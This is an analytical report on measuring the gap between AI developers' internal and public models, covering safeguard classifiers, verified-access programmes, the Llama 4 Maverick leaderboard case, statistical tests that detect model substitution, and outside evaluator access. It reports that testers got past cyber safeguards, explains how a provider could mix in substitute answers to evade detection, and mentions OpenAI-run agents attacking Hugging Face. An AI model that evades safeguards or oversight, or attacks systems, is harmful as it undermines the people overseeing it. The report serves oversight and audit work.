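Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 in this part of the card. It reasoned that Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The Opus column therefore estimates the performance a Fable 5 customer gets. The estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic ran the ExploitBench comparison with all safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. Customers who have not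 set up a fallback get less. Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it in a mode that only blocked requests.

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 ranges from under 6 points to almost 80, depending on the test. They score almost the same on CyberGym because Opus 4.8 is already good at reproducing a flaw that someone has described. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely completed the attack. If a sharing rule allowed a difference of 10 points, the developer would comply on CyberGym and breach the rule on the other three tests.

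Skilled attackers can get somewhat more out of Fable 5 than honest customers can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got answers to single questions about cyber attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to work through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task. In a public contest against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. A sharing rule should presumably count only what a customer can do without breaking the terms of use.

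### Blocked work

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers block harmless requests, and says it made them broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It advises against using the model for professional biology research or drug development. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so later harmless questions also go to the weaker model. Anthropic charges for some refusals in biology, distillation and AI development. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that wrongful blocks are rarest in these categories.

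Safety researchers have complained about more than the cyber filters. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. A commenter said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict AI research classifiers. Another reader was blocked while asking about a Forethought essay's claim that the human brain is undertrained, and couldn't tell whether the AI research filter or the biology filter was responsible.

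Anthropic says the AI development classifiers target a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The complaints suggest that the classifiers also affected work outside that set, but they don't show how often. Anthropic's 5% figure doesn't show this either, because safety researchers account for very few of the sessions it covers.

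### Verified access

Developers have responded with verified-access programmes, which lift some safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program applies to Opus, so a verified defender outside Glasswing is blocked less often but is using a weaker model.

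OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest public model before Astra. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further on security work. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal attestations.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits. Standard Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters added only half a percentage point because Sol itself was also trained to refuse. If a rule required giving outsiders the same weights without filters, Blue access would satisfy it, but Blue users could still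 use Sol for almost none of this work.

These figures measure willingness more than skill, because OpenAI designed the test around requests that models tend to refuse. Blue may help much more with the work it is meant for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. On ExploitBench, with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

AI safety researchers have fewer places to apply. A commenter on Nardo's post listed cyber programmes at both companies but could not recall one for AI research safeguards.

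### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the public release two days later, on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version can review code for security problems and write patches, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate a flaw by attacking it.

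A small group of testers got fuller access first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI chose the testers fairly or gave some companies an advantage over competitors.

The cyber scores that OpenAI published for Astra are for a version that ordinary customers could not buy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. On a newer set of flaws from June to August, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI notes that its results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". A regulator who overlooked this note and used the score as S(t) would count an ability as publicly available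 even though the public version refuses to use it.

Customers who pay the same price can also get different answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a trusted account may therefore never see the stricter behavior. Staff also work under limits. OpenAI uses tools to monitor all internal use of Astra, can stop a task, and restricted internal deployment for an initial period. A fair comparison would measure I(t) with the permissions staff have, since the bare weights may be able to do more than staff are allowed to do.

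### Price, rate limits and effort

Fable 5 and Astra both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. This was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but long tasks can still use millions of tokens. Suppose an outside researcher and a team at the developer use the same weights on the same 100 hard programming problems, and software can check the answers. Each attempt takes 200,000 input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, so it costs $2 + $10 = $12. The researcher has $1,200 and can try each problem once, while the team has $12,000 and can try each problem ten times.

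Assume that half the problems are beyond the model, and that each attempt at one of the others has a 40% chance of success. The expected numbers of solutions are

Researcher: 50 × 0.4 = 20

Team: 50 × (1 − 0.6^10) ≈ 49.7

The team solves about 30 more problems than the researcher, although both use the same weights and safeguards. If the team had 1,000 such problems, it could instead try each one once and expect 200 solutions, ten times the researcher's total. A matched evaluation with equal budgets would show no gap.

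Gains from extra attempts vary in practice. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so paying for extra attempts helps less than that calculation suggests. The 12.8-point gain is still more than four times the 3-point tolerance used in earlier examples.

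Rate limits have a similar effect even when the customer has the money. With a cap of 100 attempts a day, the researcher would need ten days to make the team's 1,000 attempts. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscribers' plans only until 22 June, and then to charge for extra usage until the company had enough computing capacity. OpenAI sells a faster mode for Astra at twice the standard price and reserves Astra Pro for its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

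Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing a model does before it answers, is another limit. OpenAI publishes Astra's best scores across all effort levels, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. The highest setting is not always the best, though, and Fable 5 did better at high effort than at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, one of Anthropic's tests of professional work. A fair comparison would let both sides choose the setting that works best for the task.

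### What a sharing rule would need to specify

The developers' case for these limits is strongest in cybersecurity. Anthropic argues that the same request can help a defender or an attacker, and that profit-seeking criminals will work hard to get past any safeguard, so the safeguards have to be broad. The AI Security Institute judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it had access to them. Fable 5 also gave the public far more than the restricted release of Mythos Preview had. OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intends in the long run, and plans to relax them for defenders. It also has a commercial reason to relax them, since Fortune reports that it considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

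The case for limiting help with AI development is weaker. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, but says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Whatever its motive, a limit on helping competitors protects its lead. Anthropic's own staff had used Mythos 5 for AI research before the release. A sharing rule would have to address this limit directly, at least for auditors and safety researchers.

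If a rule required only access to a developer's best weights, Anthropic could comply by offering Fable 5, and it could truthfully say that the public had the same model as its Glasswing partners. But the Firefox gap of almost 80 points would remain. To close it for the people who need the capability, the rule would have to specify which users are entitled to each capability, as Forethought's proposal does, and which safeguards the developer must lift for them. Where the refusals are in the weights, as with Sol, the developer would also have to provide a version trained to do the work.

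The rule would also need to set a budget in tokens, speed and effort settings, at a price the named users can afford. If staff routinely use ten times as much on a task, the regulator could require a similar allowance for outsiders or openly accept the difference as part of the tolerance. Testers should use the same kind of account as the entitled users, because limits vary between accounts. They should also score every answer they receive, including refusals and answers from a fallback model. Anthropic's fallback notices let testers count the fallback answers, but testers still have to trust the developer's label for which model answered.

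## Llama 4 Maverick and commercial APIs: testing which model is being served

A label on an answer doesn't prove which model wrote it. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, with a leaderboard score from a different version. Statistical tests can detect some such mismatches from the answers alone if the tester has a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

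### The Maverick entry on LMArena

LMArena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It uses these votes to rank the models on a scale similar to chess's Elo ratings. On 5 April 2025 Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) offered Maverick for download and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 12 April LMArena had added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

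A drop of 30 places probably overstates the difference in ability. The Decoder notes that scores often differed only slightly, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Presentation also helped the experimental version, whose answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for style, that version fell from second to fifth.

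Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since the entry's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental". According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev, researchers found a statement in Meta's fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and attributed the uneven quality that users saw elsewhere to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. That could explain why two hosts of the same weights performed differently, but not why LMArena had a different version.

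When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

LMArena responded within days, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. It released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to please human voters, and promised to update its policies. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, had first published its policy a year earlier, limiting the list to publicly available models. heise online notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, so Meta had some room to argue that a variant of a public model qualified.

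*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including the vision leaderboard, and found that providers did not have to release them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models. Private testing can still inflate a score. If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings slightly noisy, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high by chance. A regulator who took the shared model's score S(t) from such a leaderboard could therefore underestimate the access gap, even if the developer later released the winning variant.

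Arena (2026), as LMArena is now called, requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. Providers must release the model to the public within two weeks of the score's publication, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also asks providers to keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena can act on a mismatch under these rules only if someone detects it.

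### Comparing two sets of answers

Anyone with enough hardware could run the public Maverick weights and compare the answers with those of a commercial service. A word-for-word comparison would not work, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, differences in hardware and software can change the wording. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, switched it off for two small models and found that, on 100 prompts, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from a local copy.

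*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the distributions of answers. The paper focuses on companies that host Meta's Llama models for paying customers. A host can save money by quantising the weights (storing each number with fewer bits). It may also fine-tune the model or watermark its text, and customers may never find out.

The tester chooses a set of prompts and sends each one several times, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, the address where the host receives requests. The tester then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two distributions:

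MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over random pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are. If the two distributions are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the distance is zero.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the kernel scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, while the endpoint gives each answer 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the endpoint with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. One answer from each source matches with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The result is

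MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

With an exact-match kernel, this always equals the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Two samples from the same model will usually differ a little. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester pools all the answers, shuffles them into two new groups and measures the distance again. The tester repeats this about 1,000 times and concludes that the two sources differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one. With ten answers from each source in the example, split 7 to 3 and 5 to 5, about 65% of shuffles would do so, and the tester could not conclude that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each, split 70 to 30 and 50 to 50, only about 0.6% of shuffles would.

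Real answers are much longer, and a tester may never see the same one twice, so an exact-match kernel finds almost no matches. Gao and colleagues get better results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. This kernel can't detect some differences between models. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. The two never give the same answer, but the distance between them is zero because each position is A half the time in both models. The kernel still worked well on the changes that hosts are likely to make.

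In the main experiment, the models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia with up to 50 tokens each. With ten answers per passage from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of five models. This means it detected a real difference in about three trials out of four. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals.

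Testers could detect fine-tuning, the change most relevant to the Maverick case, more than half the time after a single pass through about 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. Meta's customisation of its experimental version was much more visible than this, so a tester with access to both versions could probably have told them apart.

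### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, which together offered four Llama models. To reduce false alarms, they lowered the threshold to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed only if at least half the repetitions rejected it, and it could pass by matching either the full-precision weights or a 16-bit copy. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints (35%) differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the most expensive endpoint, an audit with one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93.

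Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the team published its code and data, which lets others check the result.

A failed test doesn't show that the host used another model. The distance between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and the original was about as large as that between the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version just gave less varied text, which a change in settings could cause. Hosts may also make such changes by mistake.

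The distance also does not measure how much capability customers have lost. On a set of programming tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. Two models can make different mistakes and still get the same score. A regulator who found a mismatch would still have to run a benchmark to see whether the loss in capability exceeded the tolerance.

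### Substitutions that escape detection

Cai and colleagues asked how well such methods work when the provider tries to avoid detection. One method they examined was a text classifier, a model that learns to recognise another model's style. In earlier research, classifiers identified different models with about 98% accuracy and told larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80% accuracy. Classifiers could not tell quantised copies from the original models.

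| Change | Method and study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 13 models for another, except pairs of Llama models | Equality test, Gao and colleagues | Detected in 100% of trials |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Equality test, Gao and colleagues | Detected in 75% of trials |
| Eight-bit copies of four models | Text classifier, Cai and colleagues | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
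| Eight-bit copies of large Llama models, used for 20% of answers | Equality test, Cai and colleagues | Detected in about 5% of trials, the same as the false-alarm rate |

Substitution is harder to detect when the provider mixes in only a few substitute answers, because MMD² shrinks with the square of their share. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the provider uses the trusted model for 80% of requests and the substitute for 20%. The endpoint then returns A 66% of the time, and MMD² falls from 0.08 to 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032, which is 4% of its former size. A tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference equally well. At the prices in the 2024 audit, this would still cost less than $25 per set of prompts, so cost alone would not keep a regulator from checking.

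Larger samples also make harmless differences easier to detect. Cai and colleagues note that even reputable hosts of the same model can produce quite different output distributions because they run it on different software. A regulator who only collected more data would therefore wrongly flag more honest providers while catching more dishonest ones.

The substitutions that are hardest to detect often matter least to a sharing rule. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its eight-bit copy scored 77.84%, a difference well within the 3-point tolerance of the earlier examples. A weaker substitute can lower the average score more, even if the provider uses it rarely. One that scored 20 points lower and answered 20% of requests would lower the average by 4 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

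Asking a model what it is does little to reveal a substitution. The models Cai and colleagues questioned could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable details about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to claim another identity. With benchmarks, a provider may recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the tester's prompts should be new and resemble ordinary traffic.

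Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each possible next token, reveal much smaller changes to a model than its text does. The tester needs a reference copy of the weights and a provider that reports the scores. In March 2025 OpenAI returned scores for up to 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to hide which model it serves, and they recommend hardware that can prove which weights it is running.

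### Newer tests for closed models

Several studies in 2026 examined resellers, which accept requests for closed models such as GPT-5 and claim to pass them on to the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the equality test on three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The study warns that a reseller can pass the test and still be dishonest, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

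The strongest published detection result for resellers comes from *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The tester generates candidate questions through the official API, keeps those to which the claimed model gives stable answers, and, where useful, prefers those on which a cheaper model disagrees. If a reseller has secretly switched to the cheaper model, its answers will then differ from the claimed model's. Across 16 commercial endpoints, this method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, though, even a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would raise no false alarms about one time in 20.

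*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. Honest providers change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and add their own hidden instructions. These changes tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. The method looks for those unlikely answers. It detected low rates of substitution with few queries and did better than adapted versions of the MMD test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tests partial substitution, using 16 models from ten families, and tries to estimate what share of the answers came from a substitute. That estimate would help a regulator judge whether the substitution exceeds the tolerance.

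### When there is no trusted copy

A test of a reseller can use the developer's official API as the reference. A rival testing the developer has no independent copy of the closed model to compare against. The rival can save answers from the API and repeat the test later, as Gao and colleagues also propose, but this can show only that something has changed. The cause could be new safeguards or a routine update rather than a weaker model. If the developer had served the weaker model from the start, the rival would see no change.

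A regulator could provide the reference answers that outsiders lack. An auditor with access to the declared model could collect its answers to fresh prompts under supervision, then buy answers to the same prompts through an ordinary customer account. The auditor would have to treat declared restrictions separately. For example, an equality test would correctly detect a different model on the cyber requests that Claude Fable 5 hands to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had announced the switch.

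Even a perfect identity test cannot detect a better model that the developer never serves. When Meta released Maverick, it was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described as its most powerful model yet. Meta had already used Behemoth to produce training targets for Maverick, so Behemoth belonged in I(t), as Anthropic's Model 2 did. A customer could have confirmed that a host was serving the exact Maverick weights without learning that Behemoth existed. The public knew about Behemoth because Meta had announced it.

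## METR and the AI Security Institute: comparing internal and public models on the same tests

Customers can test only the models a developer sells, so comparing those with internal models requires an evaluator to whom the developer gives access. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models before release, usually one at a time and under terms set by the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators broader access, similar to an employee's.

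### What outside evaluators have received

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a well-documented example. METR (2026) received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, so it could measure what Sol can do when it doesn't refuse, which an ordinary customer cannot. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its coding software for tests. But METR doesn't list any other internal model to compare with Sol among what it received. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

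METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood informally that this review was about confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The existence of a better internal model would be non-public information.

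METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and seen some of the data behind them. A paper on internal deployments by Charnock and colleagues reports that David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Reviewers can correct a company's reasoning, as METR did with the staff survey in the February report, but they still depend on the company's test scores unless they can run the tests themselves.

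The AI Security Institute often has little time to test a model. It and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The institute also tests safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers to attack. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). These tests help show how much of a shared model's ability the safeguards keep from customers, but they reveal little about models the developer does not share.

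An evaluator may also test a different version from the one customers later get. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints, and a model can change a lot in the last weeks before release. A regulator would need an identity test, like those for commercial APIs, to check whether the version on sale is the one that was evaluated.

### Access levels

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it concrete. At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator can only send the model requests and read its responses (black-box access). AL2 adds some access to the model's inner workings, and AL3 gives full access to them.

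| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Requests, answers and chain of thought; intermediate checkpoints; versions without refusal training; a switch to turn classifiers off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; log probabilities; classifier responses | The model's internal activity; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to the classifiers |
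| Information | System prompt, tools, safeguards, and brief statements about internal test results | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, especially when release depends on the result |

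METR's access to Sol resembled the model access in AL1. The institute had only a few days with Sonnet 4.5, far fewer than AL1's 20 business days. As of January 2026, the paper found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods, which AL3 allows, on a closed model.

A comparison under a sharing rule would need at least AL2. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting alone does not, and log probabilities let the evaluator estimate performance from fewer samples. However, an evaluator could use log probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked fine-tuning method could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 feasible for developers, because secure APIs and non-disclosure agreements can contain most of the risk.

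The three levels describe how deeply an evaluator may examine a model the developer has already put forward. None of them requires the developer to list its other models.

### What followed the September 2026 pledge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.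 Pre-release tests would also miss a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release.

Amodei called in September for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed a White House accord that commits them to independent assessment. The pledge and the accord are voluntary.

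Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

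Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR, the only one in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

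OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models | Checkpoints and records from that run |
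| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

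Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own work, and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

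All four projects concern alignment and safeguards, and none is set up to measure how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones. Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models, so if it found that one was far stronger than anything on sale, it could tell only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to what a sharing rule needs, because METR's staff have broad access and Anthropic can't veto their findings on its practices.

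### A matched evaluation, step by step

In a matched evaluation, the developer first lists every model that does privileged work inside the company and states how each relates to the public models. The evaluator then picks the strongest candidates, possibly a different one for each type of capability, and records a digital fingerprint of their weights and of the shared model's weights so that nobody can swap them later.

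The evaluator then draws the test tasks at random from a secret pool. If the tasks or close variants were in the training data, a model may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the tasks. The OpenAI playbook recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. It also warns about broken tasks, such as those with missing files or wrong answer keys. The evaluator should remove these before testing either model.

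Before testing begins, the evaluator fixes the harness and the budget. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model retry after mistakes. The budget covers tokens, attempts, time and cost. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends either one shared harness or a fixed set that the evaluator chooses in advance. A custom harness for every task and system would be ideal, but OpenAI considers that impractical. The evaluator also decides in advance how to score refusals and cheating.

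Next the evaluator tries to get the best performance from both models, using practice tasks that won't appear in the final test, and puts more effort into the internal one. Staff who use that model every day know which prompts and tools work best, so the evaluator should interview them and inspect their setup.

Finally, both models attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator compares the results task by task. If possible, whoever scores the answers should not know which model produced them.

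### A worked example

Suppose a rule allows a difference of 5 percentage points. An evaluator runs an internal model and a shared model on 300 tasks, with one attempt per task. The internal model solves 180 tasks (60%) and the shared model solves 156 (52%).

| | Shared model solves | Shared model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model solves | 141 | 39 | 180 |
| Internal model fails | 15 | 105 | 120 |
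| Total | 156 | 144 | 300 |

The models get the same result on 246 tasks, so those tasks don't contribute to the difference. Of the other 54, only the internal model solves b = 39, and only the shared model solves c = 15. With n = 300 tasks, the difference is

(b − c) / n = (39 − 15) / 300 = 8 points

The standard error, a measure of how much this difference would vary by chance if the evaluator drew new tasks, is

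√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(54 − 1.92) / 300 ≈ 2.4 points

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, is about 3.3 to 12.7 points. The evaluator can be confident that the internal model is better, because the interval excludes zero. But the interval includes the 5-point tolerance, so the true difference could be within the tolerance or well above it.

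With 1,200 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error halves to about 1.2 points and the interval narrows to roughly 5.6–10.4. The whole interval is above 5, which shows a breach. About 750 tasks would have been just enough to show it.

Comparing the models task by task reduces the number of tasks needed for a given precision. If the evaluator had given each model its own random set of 300 tasks, chance differences in difficulty would have widened the interval to about 0.1 to 15.9. Matching the paired test's precision would then have required about 850 tasks per model.

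The rule must also specify whether the regulator has to prove a breach or the developer has to prove compliance. The 300-task result would not be enough to prove either. If the true difference were 2 points, and the two models again got different results on 18% of tasks, an honest developer would need about 770 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 5 points.

The price of a large test depends on how long the tasks are. At $12 per attempt, as in the earlier example of an outside researcher, running both models once on 1,200 tasks would cost $28,800. Long cyber tasks can use 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 at GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, depending on how many are output tokens. At those prices, the same test would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million. Someone also has to write 1,200 new tasks and keep them secret.

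### How test conditions change the result

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The lower score came from the foundation's provider-neutral Standard harness, and the foundation treats it as the fair basis for comparing companies. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time.

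The same model's two scores differ by 37.2 points, more than seven times the tolerance in the worked example. If a developer tested its internal model with the first harness and its shared model with the second, the shared model could appear far stronger even if the internal model were better. OpenAI saw a similar effect in simulated networks built for hacking tests, where GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant details.

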